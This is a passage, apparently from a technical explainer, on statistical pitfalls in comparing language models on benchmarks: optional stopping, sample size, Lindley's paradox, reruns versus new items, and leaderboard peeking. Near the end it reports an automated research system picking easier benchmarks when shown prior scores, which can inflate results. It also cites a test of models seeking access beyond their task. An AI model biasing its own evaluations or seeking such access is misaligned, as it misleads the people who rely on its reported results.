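Readers who see only significant gains will see this exaggeration under any stopping plan. If every team collected 2,000 items and tested once, the average lead over all teams would be exactly one point, but the average among the significant results would be 1.9. Stopping at the first significant look makes the exaggeration worse, because a gap has to be larger to reach significance on fewer items, and the team collects no further data that might shrink it. In some of Reinagel's simulated experiments that crossed the threshold by luck, the p-value rose back above 0.05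 as the sample grew.

Repeated looks also make confidence intervals less reliable. If a team stops at a significant result, its ordinary 95% interval will always exclude zero. With 100 looks at two equally accurate models, 37% of teams would report such an interval, and all of those intervals would miss the true difference of zero.

### Stops that leave the false-positive rate alone

Anscombe's argument about random sample sizes implies that stopping does not raise the false-positive rate if the decision to stop is unrelated to the results, as when a budget set in advance runs out. The argument no longer applies if a manager extends the budget because the result is nearly significant.

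Abandoning a comparison because the early results look poor doesn't raise the false-positive rate either, even though the decision depends on the data. Suppose the team plans a single test after 2,000 items but gives up at 1,000 if the p-value there is above 0.5. This rule can only remove false positives, because any comparison that continues still has to pass the same test at 2,000 items. Here it lowers the rate from 5% to about 4.5%, and when the models are equal, half of all comparisons stop after 1,000 items.

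Abandoning these comparisons lowers power, because some of them would have reached significance. If A's true lead is one point, power falls from about 27% to 25%. Statisticians call this kind of stop *futility stopping*, and Arviv and colleagues include it among the rules they recommend for evaluating models.

If a team that gives up early on poor results also stops early for good ones, the false-positive rate rises, because each early look is another chance of a false positive. The team must also count an abandoned comparison as a failure to find a difference. If it starts again with fresh items after each failure and reports only the attempt that succeeds, each attempt is an independent test, and five attempts give a false-positive rate of 23%.

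## What does sample size do to a p-value?

Even if a team fixes its sample size in advance and tests once, the p-value for a given gap falls as the number of items grows. To see how quickly, score each item +1 if only model A answers it correctly, −1 if only model B does, and 0 if they agree. The sum of these paired differences is A's lead in correct answers. If A is truly better, its lead grows on average in proportion to the number of items n. The chance variation in the lead grows only in proportion to √n, because the variances of independent items add up and the standard deviation is the square root of their sum. Dividing the lead by its chance variation gives

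z = (n × gap) / (σ × √n) = (gap / σ) × √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If the models disagree on a share d of the items, σ² is d minus the square of the gap, so σ is close to √d when the gap is small.

Suppose that A's true accuracy is 0.5 points higher than B's and that they disagree on 10% of items, which makes σ 0.316. If the observed gap equals the true one, the results at three sample sizes are:

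| Items | Discordant items | A's lead in correct answers | z | Two-sided p-value | 95% confidence interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1.58 | 0.11 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 5.00 | 0.0000006 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

With a gap of 0.5 points, the p-value reaches 0.05 at (1.96 × 0.316 / 0.005)², or about 15,400 items, which is more than the 14,042 in MMLU. The measured gap would vary above and below 0.5 points from sample to sample, so only about half of the teams testing 15,400 items would get a significant result.

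If the models are equally accurate, z doesn't grow with n because the observed gap shrinks as fast as its standard error. The p-value is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When there is a real difference, larger samples make small p-values more common, as *To P or not to P* (Lew, 2013) explains.

The n in the formula is the number of independent items, which can be much smaller than the number of questions. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and found a gap of 6.6 points between the models ranked fourth and fifth. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect this gap with 80% power. But the gap came largely from particular subjects, and allowing for this raises the requirement to 13,621 questions and lowers z from about 15 to about 2.6.

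### Significant gaps that are too small to matter

Benavoli and colleagues argue that no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so researchers know that the null hypothesis is false before they run the experiment. Two different models would have the same average score over a vast population of questions only by coincidence. If the true gap is not exactly zero, z grows without limit as n increases, and a test with a large enough sample will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis. A significant result would then mainly show that the team had collected enough data.

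However, very small gaps need very large samples to reach significance. If 10% of items are discordant, a gap of 0.1 points needs about 380,000 items and a gap of 0.01 points needs about 38 million. Most benchmarks are far smaller, but a team that generates its questions automatically might reach 380,000.

A gap has *practical significance* if it is large enough to affect a decision, such as which model to use. Berger and Sellke (1987) trace the distinction between statistical and practical significance back at least to Berkson in 1938.

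Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers, naive Bayes and a related method called AODE, on 54 datasets. For one dataset, hepatitis, they split the data into ten parts and tested each classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. They did this for ten different splits, which gave 100 differences in accuracy. The p-value was 0.077 when they used 15 of the differences and 0.048 when they used all 100. The differences lay within one percentage point, which they consider too small to matter.

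The example shows that a trivial difference can become significant, but not that more data of this kind would always lead to rejecting the null hypothesis. The 100 tests reused the same cases, so Benavoli and colleagues used a version of the t-test that allows for the overlap. Its squared standard error is proportional to 1/n + 1/9, where n is the number of differences. Adding splits shrinks 1/n but leaves the 1/9 unchanged. If the average difference and its spread stayed the same, unlimited repetition would lower the p-value only from 0.048 to about 0.037.

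Exact equality is also plausible in some comparisons. *A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) gives the example of two genes on different chromosomes, which have no linkage. Similarly, a machine learning team might rewrite the software that runs a model and check that the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

Even if two models can't be exactly equal, a test can help show which is ahead. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, explain that a one-sided p-value is approximately the probability that the observed difference has the wrong sign, provided that nobody had a special reason to expect a difference of zero and little was known about its size beforehand. In the 10,000-item row of the table, the one-sided p-value is 0.057, so under these assumptions there is roughly a 6% chance that A is the worse model.

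### Lindley's paradox

Lindley was mainly concerned with cases where equality is plausible, and showed that a result can then be significant at the 5% level even when a Bayesian calculation makes the null hypothesis 95% probable. He gave the null hypothesis a prior probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over a range of alternatives as wide as the standard deviation of one observation. He kept the p-value at 0.05 (z = 1.96) and increased the sample size. The probability that the null hypothesis is true, given the data, was 16% with 10 observations, 50% with 300, 85% with 10,000 and 95% with 100,000. Wagenmakers and Ly show that Harold Jeffreys had described the same conflict repeatedly since 1935, which is why many people call it the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

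The paradox arises because a fixed z corresponds to a smaller and smaller gap as n grows. With 10% discordant items, a p-value of 0.05 requires a gap of about 2 points on 1,000 items but only 0.06 points on a million. The null hypothesis predicts a result this many standard errors from zero equally well at every sample size, while the alternative predicts it less and less well because most of the gaps it allows are far larger than the one observed. Jeffreys compared the coincidences the two hypotheses require and wrote, "In each case we adopt the less remarkable coincidence."

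The *Bayes factor* measures this as the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the observed data. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, give a simple approximation for p-values below 0.10:

Bayes factor for the null hypothesis ≈ 3 × p × √n

A *unit-information prior* spreads the alternative hypothesis so widely that it carries only as much information as one observation. With this prior, data with a p-value of 0.05 are 1.5 times as probable under the null hypothesis as under the alternative at n = 100, and 15 times as probable at n = 10,000.

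The unit-information prior is much too wide for comparing two models with similar scores. In the running example, the difference on a single item has a standard deviation of 32 points, so this prior gives about a 75% probability to gaps of more than 10 points. But two models that disagree on 10% of items can be at most 10 points apart. Someone comparing successive versions of a model might expect gaps of about one point. The table shows the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis under both assumptions, with the p-value fixed at 0.05.

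| Items | Observed gap, in points | Alternative with a standard deviation of 32 points | Alternative with a standard deviation of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 15 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 46 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 146 | 4.6 |

Bayes factors for the null hypothesis below 1 favour a difference between the models. The paradox still occurs with the narrower alternative, but it takes 1,000 times as many items to reach the same Bayes factor. Robert (2013) notes in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that the Bayes factor for the null grows without limit for almost any prior. For benchmarks with 1,000 to 10,000 items, a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence of a difference under the narrower alternative, because the data are not quite twice as probable if the models differ. Aust and colleagues cite a bound of about 2.5 for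 this ratio across a wide class of priors, so a p-value of 0.05 is not strong evidence under any of them.

### What the paradox assumes

Lindley thought the null hypothesis must put a lump of probability on a gap of exactly zero. Wagenmakers and Ly argue that it only needs to be more concentrated around zero than the alternative. The conflict is milder in that case. If the null hypothesis allows gaps with a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the alternative allows gaps with a standard deviation of 1 point, the Bayes factor for the null levels off at 10 as n grows, instead of increasing forever.

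The result also depends on the alternative staying equally wide as the sample grows. Bartlett suggested in 1957 that it should narrow, because researchers who expect small effects collect more data. Wagenmakers and Ly object that people have many other reasons to collect large samples, and that the data could never strongly support the null hypothesis if the alternative kept narrowing. Bartlett's suggestion also doesn't suit public benchmarks, because their creators chose the number of items without knowing which models people would compare.

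Another approach is to compare the null hypothesis with the single gap that fits the data best. With a z of 1.96, the data are always 6.8 times as probable under the best-fitting gap as under equality. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that this ratio agrees with the p-value at every sample size. However, the alternative is chosen after seeing the data, so the comparison can never favour the null hypothesis.

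An example from Wagenmakers and Ly helps resolve the conflict. They constructed three datasets with 20, 82 and 332 observations. In each, the effect had only a 2% chance of being negative if it existed, but the Bayes factors for an effect were 2, 1 and 1/2, respectively. Someone can therefore doubt that an effect exists while being confident that it is positive if it does. An exact tie between two models with different weights is hard to believe, so the direction and size of the gap usually matter more than whether there is one.

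### Frequentist answers to the paradox

A frequentist can respond by lowering alpha as the sample grows. Researchers usually keep alpha at 0.05 and use all the extra data to increase power, but a very large sample lets them reduce both false positives and false negatives. With 100,000 items and 10% discordance, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points. A cut-off of five standard errors would give a false positive in fewer than one in a million comparisons of equally accurate models, and miss a true gap of one percentage point about as rarely. Wagenmakers and Ly report that Egon Pearson, who helped to develop the theory of hypothesis tests, considered a lower alpha for large samples "quite legitimate".

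It is less clear how quickly alpha should fall. Particle physicists use a threshold of about five standard errors for discoveries, regardless of how much data they have. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) accepts that the threshold should become stricter as data accumulate, but finds no obvious way to do this.

Others keep the test and add a calculation about the size of the gap. Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the ‘spurious significance’ associated with large data*, recommends *post-data severity*. For the claim that A leads by more than half a point, severity is the probability of getting a smaller gap than the one observed if A's true lead were exactly half a point. With 1,000 items and a p-value of 0.05, the observed gap is 2 points and the severity is 93%, so the data support the claim well. With 100,000 items and the same p-value, the observed gap is 0.2 points and the severity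 is 0.1%, so the data count strongly against the claim, although both results are equally significant.

### Small benchmarks miss real gaps and exaggerate others

A significance test on a small benchmark usually misses modest gaps. In 11 of Kotawala's 40 leaderboard comparisons, the benchmark had too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Those 11 included all seven gaps of 2 points or less and none above 5 points.

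A non-significant result on a small benchmark doesn't show that two models are equal. When Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers, the p-value was 0.62 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. Nearly all the differences on the first dataset were within one point, which suggests that the classifiers perform about equally well there. On the second, the differences varied much more, and either classifier could have been noticeably better.

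Significant gaps tend to overstate the true gap even without early stopping, especially on small benchmarks. In the running example, A's true lead is 0.5 points, but on 1,000 items a gap must be about 2 points or more to be significant. Every team that reports a significant result will therefore overstate the gap by a factor of roughly four or more.

| Items | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant gap, in points | Average significant lead for A, in points |
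|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 1.96 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 35% | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

At 1,000 items, about one in eleven significant results would favour B, the worse model. A larger sample solves the problem, and a team can calculate before the evaluation how many items it needs.

### What to report beside the p-value

A p-value of 0.05 can come from a two-point gap on 1,000 items or a 0.06-point gap on a million, so a report should also give the observed gap, its confidence interval and the number of items. For paired comparisons, it should include the number of discordant items (those only one model got right), which determines most of the standard error. Lew defends p-values as indices of evidence but argues that a p-value alone does not measure the evidence. In his account, a p-value and its sample size together identify a likelihood function, which shows how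 well the data support each possible effect size.

The interval also helps distinguish, as Sadeqi Azer and colleagues do, between the claim that one system differs from another and the claim that it is better by at least some margin, such as one point. For gemma and Llama on HellaSwag, where the two versions of McNemar's test disagreed about significance, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.0 to 0.9 points. Because the whole interval is below one point, anyone who needs a lead of at least one point before switching models can decide against switching without choosing between the tests.

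## Do repeated runs on the same benchmark count as new data?

A larger sample lowers the p-value for a real gap only if the added results are independent of the earlier ones. Once a team has used every item in a benchmark, the easiest way to get more results is to run the models again, but a second run only produces new answers to the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain many items that suit model A, every run will favour A.

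What a team should add depends on which source of chance it wants to average out.

| What the team adds | Chance variation that it averages out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same source | Which items the benchmark happens to contain, and randomness in the answers | Whether the source represents the task |
| Repeated answers to the same items | Randomness in the answers | Which items the benchmark happens to contain |
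| New training seeds | Luck in a particular training run | Which items the benchmark happens to contain |
| New cross-validation splits | Which cases serve for training and which for testing | Which cases the dataset happens to contain |
| New benchmarks | Which subjects or languages the team happens to test | Whether the benchmarks represent the intended use |

Training seeds need separate treatment because a lucky training run can improve a model on many items at once, so adding items doesn't average the luck out. If retraining typically shifts the gap between two training methods by one point, comparing one trained model per method leaves an uncertainty of one point however large the benchmark is. Training four models per method reduces it to half a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, and on the nq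 benchmark it found significant differences more often than alpha would predict. Those differences may have been real, but they weren't evidence of a better training method, since both models in each pair were trained the same way.

The choice of benchmarks works in a similar way. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a paper on multilingual evaluation, splits the variance of a model's scores into variance between languages and variance between repeated measurements within a language. A thousand more questions in German reduce only the part within German, so the number of languages matters more for a claim about languages in general.

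### The standard error with several answers per item

Suppose models A and B each answer n items k times. Each model has some true probability of answering a given item correctly, and the difference between the two probabilities varies from item to item. The variance of this difference is the *between-item variance*, σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup>. On any one item, the score difference between a single answer from A and one from B is +1, 0 or −1, and it varies randomly around the item's true difference. Its variance, averaged over items, is the *within-item variance*, σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>.

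Averaging k answers per model divides the scatter's variance by k but does nothing to the true difference, so the average for one item has variance σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>/k. The gap is the mean of n such averages from independent items, which gives

variance of the gap = (σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>/k) / n

More items shrink both parts, while more answers per item shrink only the within-item part.

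Suppose models A and B each answer 500 items 10 times, and the difference between their scores has a between-item variance of 0.08 and a within-item variance of 0.04. The standard error of the difference is √((0.08 + 0.004)/500) = 0.013, or 1.3 points. A team that treats all 5,000 answers from each model as independent would calculate √(0.12/5000) = 0.005, or 0.5 points. If A leads by 1.2 points, the team would get a z of 2.45 and a two-sided p-value of 0.014. The correct z is 0.93, with a p-value of 0.35.

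The mistake gets worse with every run, because the pooled standard error keeps shrinking while the correct one barely changes. The last column of the table shows how often the pooled calculation finds a significant difference at α = 0.05 when the models are equally accurate over the whole population of items.

| Answers per item | Correct standard error, in points | Pooled standard error, in points | False-positive rate of the pooled test |
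|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.49 | 46% |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.15 | 81% |

The pooled figure of 0.49 would be right for 5,000 different items with one answer each. Ten answers to each of 500 items give only as much information as one answer to each of 714 items, and no number of reruns could raise the equivalent number of items above 750.

A team can avoid the mistake without estimating the two variances. It can average the differences for each item and run a paired test on the 500 averages, whose spread already includes both kinds of variation. Or it can estimate the standard error by drawing whole items at random, each with all of its answers, as Chandrahas's software does.

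Rewording a question doesn't make it a new item either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions, each worded six ways, to test whether a model seeks resources or access beyond what its task needs. It counts the 180 prompts as 30 independent units because answers to paraphrases of one question are correlated.

### The same mistake in cross-validation

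Researchers who train models on small datasets had this problem long before language models. The 100 differences in accuracy on the hepatitis dataset came from ten rounds of *10-fold cross-validation*, in which each tenth of the cases is the test set once per round. Because all ten rounds reuse the same cases, a t-test on the 100 differences can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The differences are not independent, because any two training sets from the same round share eight ninths of their cases. Benavoli and colleagues credit Dietterich's 1998 study with showing that the ordinary t-test has a false positive rate much larger than alpha on such results. In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio argued that most tests of the time were flawed because they ignored the variation from the choice of training set. They published a conference version in 1999 and a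 fuller one in 2003, which gave the field its standard correction.

Suppose that there are J differences, each with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and that any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean is

σ<sup>2</sup> × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

which never falls below ρσ<sup>2</sup>. The researchers can't observe σ<sup>2</sup> directly. Correlated results lie closer together than independent ones, so the variance S<sup>2</sup> that they measure among the differences is on average only (1 − ρ)σ<sup>2</sup>. Putting this into the formula gives a squared standard error of S<sup>2</sup> × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

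The value of ρ is still missing, and Nadeau and Bengio proved that no unbiased estimator of it exists. As an approximation, they set it to the share of the data that serves for testing. The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) then becomes the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set:

standard error = S × √(1/J + test size / training size)

With ten rounds of 10-fold cross-validation, J is 100 and the added term is 1/9. The square root of 1/J + 1/9 is 0.348, compared with 0.1 without the correction, so the ordinary standard error is about 3.5 times too small. If the assumed correlation were exactly right, the uncorrected test would produce a false positive 57% of the time when comparing equally good algorithms.

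Benavoli and colleagues applied the corrected test to all 54 of their datasets and found 19 significant differences. Converting their published p-values back to those of the ordinary t-test gives 36 significant differences. Some differences remain clearly significant after the correction. On the anneal dataset, for example, the t-statistic falls from 12.3 to 3.5, which still gives a p-value of 0.0007.

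The correction is a rule of thumb. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits into training and test data, and other researchers later applied it to cross-validation, where the test sets within a round don't overlap. Its main effect is to stop the standard error from shrinking to zero as runs are added, and this doesn't depend on the exact value of ρ. Similarly, repeating answers to benchmark items can't bring the squared standard error below σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup>/n.

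### When reruns do settle the question

Everything so far treats the benchmark as a sample from a wider population. If the team cares only about these 500 items, the between-item variance drops out, and what remains is

variance of the gap = σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup> / (nk)

Every rerun then counts fully as new data. In the worked example, the standard error falls to √(0.04/5000) = 0.0028, or 0.28 points, so the 1.2-point lead has a z of 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.00002. The same answers are therefore strong evidence that A scores higher on this benchmark, but they don't establish whether A would score higher on another 500 items of the same kind.

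*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the average on the fixed questions *benchmark accuracy* and the average over the wider population *generalized accuracy*. It notes that two models may differ significantly in one but not the other. NIST doesn't prefer either measure, but asks evaluators to state which one they are estimating. The pooled calculation doesn't estimate the uncertainty of either. In the worked example, its standard error of 0.49 points is 2.6 times too small for generalized accuracy and 1.7 times too large for benchmark accuracy.

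Sometimes the fixed questions are the real target. Wang's examples include a driving theory test with public questions and a set of important open problems. The same applies to a company that wants a model to process the same 500 forms every month. Most benchmarks are different. Few people care, for example, whether a model can solve the particular school mathematics problems in a benchmark.

Leaderboards are harder to classify. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, take the fixed benchmark as the target, because a leaderboard ranks models by their average score on it. They state that their comparisons don't extend to unseen items. This is consistent, but a reader who uses the leaderboard to pick a model for other work needs a comparison that does extend to unseen items, and rerunning the same benchmark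 can't provide one.

Even for a fixed benchmark, repeated runs count as new data only if they are independent. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't guarantee this if the runs share a cache or other state on the model provider's side. If the provider returns the same stored answer ten times, the evaluator should count it as one observation.

Enough reruns, like enough items, will make any difference significant. Wang imagines one model that answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Enough answers would establish that the second model is better. But someone who asked either model each question many times and took the majority answer would get almost every question right. Reruns measure the average quality of a single answer, so the team still has to decide how large a gap matters and how it will use the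 model.

### Measurements on language models

How much a rerun helps depends on the sizes of the two variances. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by giving 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two prompts. A model's five attempts at a problem all passed or all failed in about 80% of cases, so repetition had little variation to average out. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval for a typical model's score by 14%, and by 23% for the model that varied most. Pooling the runs made intervals about half the correct width for generalizing to new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

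Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's choice of words less random than in many evaluations, so reruns could help more in other set-ups. The pattern also appears in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in second-language teaching with three runs per task, where differences between tasks account for 85% to 92% of the variance of a model's score.

Rerunning a benchmark affects model rankings more than it affects standard errors. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, at a temperature of 0.7. Models in the GPT-4 family switched between right and wrong answers on about 35% of the problems, and Grok-4 on about 10%. Ten of 12 single-run rankings ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking that combined the three runs. Averaging three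 runs lowered the standard error by only about 5%, whereas tripling the number of independent problems would have lowered it by 42%.

Gao and colleagues saw similar instability on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In 9 of 20 runs, the order of the models differed from their order over all 20, always because three closely matched models had changed places. Averaging several runs stabilizes the order on these problems, but it makes that order more likely to hold on different problems only by removing the noise in the answers.

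Wang's finding that reruns can greatly increase power seems to contradict this, but Zhou and colleagues measured the variance of one model's score, while Wang measured the variance of the gap between two models on the same items. A single model's score varies mainly because some items are harder than others. Pairing cancels most of that variation but not the randomness of the answers, since each model contributes its own.

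Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that the randomness of the answers usually contributed more to the uncertainty of a gap than the choice of items. On 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from the randomness of the answers. If it were exactly half, the between-item variance would be a quarter of the within-item variance, and unlimited reruns would reduce the uncertainty as much as using five times as many items with one answer each. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a gap between two typical models must reach about 8 points to be significant in a paired test with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points when the test averages over many answers.

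Reruns help most when the two models are nearly the same. Wang compared two versions of a model, both trained from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from variation in the answers. One answer per task gave a z-score of 1.7. Averaging the results from five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, close to the 3.8 that five times as many independent tasks would have given.

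The value of a rerun depends on how evenly one model's advantage is spread across the items. If A is better than B by the same amount on every item, the between-item variance of the gap is zero and repeated answers are as informative as new items. If A is much better on some items and much worse on others, the gap depends heavily on which items the benchmark contains, and reruns hardly help. Temperature also matters. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of items contributed more uncertainty than the variation in answers at a temperature of 0.2, but less at 0.8.

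A team can find out which case it is in by running both models two or three times and keeping the results for each item. Changes in the total score between runs are much less informative. In Wang's simulation of 100 items and five runs, estimating run-to-run noise from the five totals gave about 500 times the variance of estimating it from the separate items.

If new items are available, they usually give a more precise estimate than repeats for the same number of answers. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, for individual scores in their data, repeating problems becomes worthwhile once a new, verified problem takes more resources to produce than about 3.5 answers.

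### Variation that reruns leave hidden

A rerun normally keeps the prompt and the grading method the same, so it can't show how much the result depends on them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined evaluations in which one language model grades another's answers. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of grader and the wording of the prompt.

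On the safety benchmark, which had 141 items and three grading models, about 73% of the variance came from the graders and from how their judgements varied with the item and the prompt. Messing estimated that using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one grader and one prompt.

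More data can make the intervals less trustworthy. Messing used a single grader and prompt to judge matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. At 2,000 matches, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one grader's judgments. Graders matter less when a benchmark has an answer key. On MMLU, which has one, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompts for less than 3%.

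Several published benchmarks report intervals that reflect only the variation between reruns. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The intervals on its leaderboard come from repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and for the software that gives each model its instructions and tools, the intervals widened and no longer separated any of the pairs.

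## When does a benchmark comparison stop because of its results?

The number of seeds, items or benchmarks in a comparison often depends on the results so far. Suppose a team trains two methods with three seeds each, gets a p-value of 0.08 and trains three more seeds of each. If it pools all six seeds per method and tests again, this is optional stopping. If it drops the first three and tests only the new ones, this is *selection among attempts*, because the team has run two complete comparisons and reports the one with the better result.

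Optional stopping and selection both raise the false-positive rate, and selection raises it faster. To correct for optional stopping, a reader needs to know when the team looked at its results, and to correct for selection, how many attempts there were.

| What people do | What the results decide | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Add seeds after a near miss | How many seeds to run | Optional stopping if all seeds count, selection if only the better ones do |
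| Extend an evaluation when two models look close | How many items to use | Optional stopping |
| Read a leaderboard while scores arrive | When to act on the ranking | Optional stopping, for every pair of models at once |
| Add benchmarks until one favours the new method | How many benchmarks to run and which to report | Both |
| Test several variants and report the best | Which score to publish | Selection, or both if a good score ends the search |

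### Adding seeds or items to a close comparison

How much extra seeds raise the false positive rate depends on the rule for adding them. Suppose the two methods are equally good and the team knows how much its results vary between seeds. If it adds a second batch of the same size only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20, then tests all the seeds together, it will find a significant difference 6.8% of the time. If it adds the batch after every non-significant result, the rate is 8.3%.

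Some automated systems follow a written rule that makes stopping depend on the results. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a framework in which a language model runs experiments on aerospace control problems. The framework measures how much a fixed baseline varies between seeds, then checks the model's best result with a new seed to protect against selection, since the best run may have been lucky. It adds a second seed only if the first is inconclusive, which is a mild form of optional stopping.

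Khosravi and Huo (2026) write in *Rank Confidence Sequences* that evaluation is expensive, so evaluators stop early when the ranking seems clear and run more items only when two models seem close. They give no figures for how often this happens.

Extending a benchmark because of its results can bias a comparison even if nobody calculates a p-value. Suppose a team announces whichever model has the higher score, but first doubles the number of items once if its own model is behind. If the two models are equally accurate, the team's model leads at the first look half the time. In another 12.5% of cases it starts behind and is ahead after the extension, so the team announces a win 62.5% of the time.

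In some evaluation methods, the sample size depends on the results by design. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers on making evaluations cheaper. One group of methods tests models in stages and stops once a score, a rank or the gap between two models is settled, although models with similar performance may still need almost the whole benchmark. Ling and colleagues add that early stopping is reliable only with a valid sequential rule, one that accounts for repeated looks at the results.

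*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software that keeps sampling until an estimate is precise enough. In a paired comparison, this is much safer than stopping at a small p-value, because the precision depends mainly on how many items only one model gets right, and hardly at all on which model that is. But the items have to come in random order. Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, can shuffle them but doesn't by default. If a benchmark lists its items by subject, an unshuffled evaluation that stops early covers only the first few subjects.

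### Watching a leaderboard while scores arrive

Khosravi and Huo simulated what happens when people watch a ranking of several models. Six models, all with a true accuracy of 60.2%, answered 2,000 items. The items varied in difficulty, so the models tended to fail on the same ones. Khosravi and Huo looked at the results after every ten items, 200 times in all, and each time tested every model against every other in both directions, for 30 tests per look. They used Holm's correction, which tightens the thresholds so that the chance of any false statement at one look stays below 5%. They ran 5,000 trials. Since the models were equally accurate, they counted a trial as wrong if any look ranked one model above another.

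| True accuracies | Looks | Wrong trials, exact McNemar test | Wrong trials, paired z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six equal | 1 | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| All six equal | 200 | 30% | 51% |
| Two tied pairs | 200 | 9.7% | 18% |
| No ties, but some gaps of 0.4 points | 200 | 4.6% | 11.7% |

A method that Khosravi and Huo designed for repeated looks was wrong in only 1.6% of trials with six equal models.

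They attribute the increase to the repeated looks alone, since both tests are valid at a single planned look. That explanation is right for the McNemar test, but the z-test probably has an additional problem at the earliest looks, because its normal approximation works well after 2,000 items but poorly after ten. Suppose that after ten items, model A has correctly answered five that model B missed, and B has answered none that A missed. The z-test gives a z of 3.0, just past the 2.94 that Holm's correction requires for the strongest of 30 results. The exact one-sided p-value is 1/32, which is far too large to pass the same correction.

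The rates of 30% and 51% apply when someone acts on the first ranking that looks decisive, for example by ending the evaluation or choosing a model. If they watch the scores but always wait for all 2,000 items before acting, the single-look rate of 3.3% or 3.6% applies.

Exact ties are also the worst case, and real models seldom tie exactly. Khosravi and Huo repeated the exercise with the 20 highest-scoring models on a public leaderboard, using six benchmarks and 50 random item orders for each. The standard methods made a false statement in at most 2 of the 50 orders, except for a McNemar test on a benchmark whose graded scores don't suit that test. The correct ranking was defined as the one on the full benchmark, which the sample gradually comes to include, so the low error rate doesn't extend to rankings on new items.

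### Adding benchmarks until one favours the new method

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the old one, and a team tries them on one benchmark after another. In a two-sided test at 5%, the new method has a 2.5% chance of coming out significantly better on each benchmark. The chance that this happens at least once is 12% after five benchmarks, 22% after ten and 40% after twenty. If the team stops at the first significantly better result and reports only that benchmark, it combines optional stopping with selection. Reporting every benchmark and testing the average removes the selection but not the optional stopping.

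A team's choice of benchmarks can be biased even if it doesn't depend on the team's own results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) asked The AI Scientist v2, a system that uses language models to produce whole research papers, to pick 4 of 20 artificial benchmarks. When the instructions listed the best previous score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when they did not. The system chose before running any experiments, so this is neither optional stopping nor selection among its own attempts, but it could still make a method look better than it is.

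### Reporting the best of several variants

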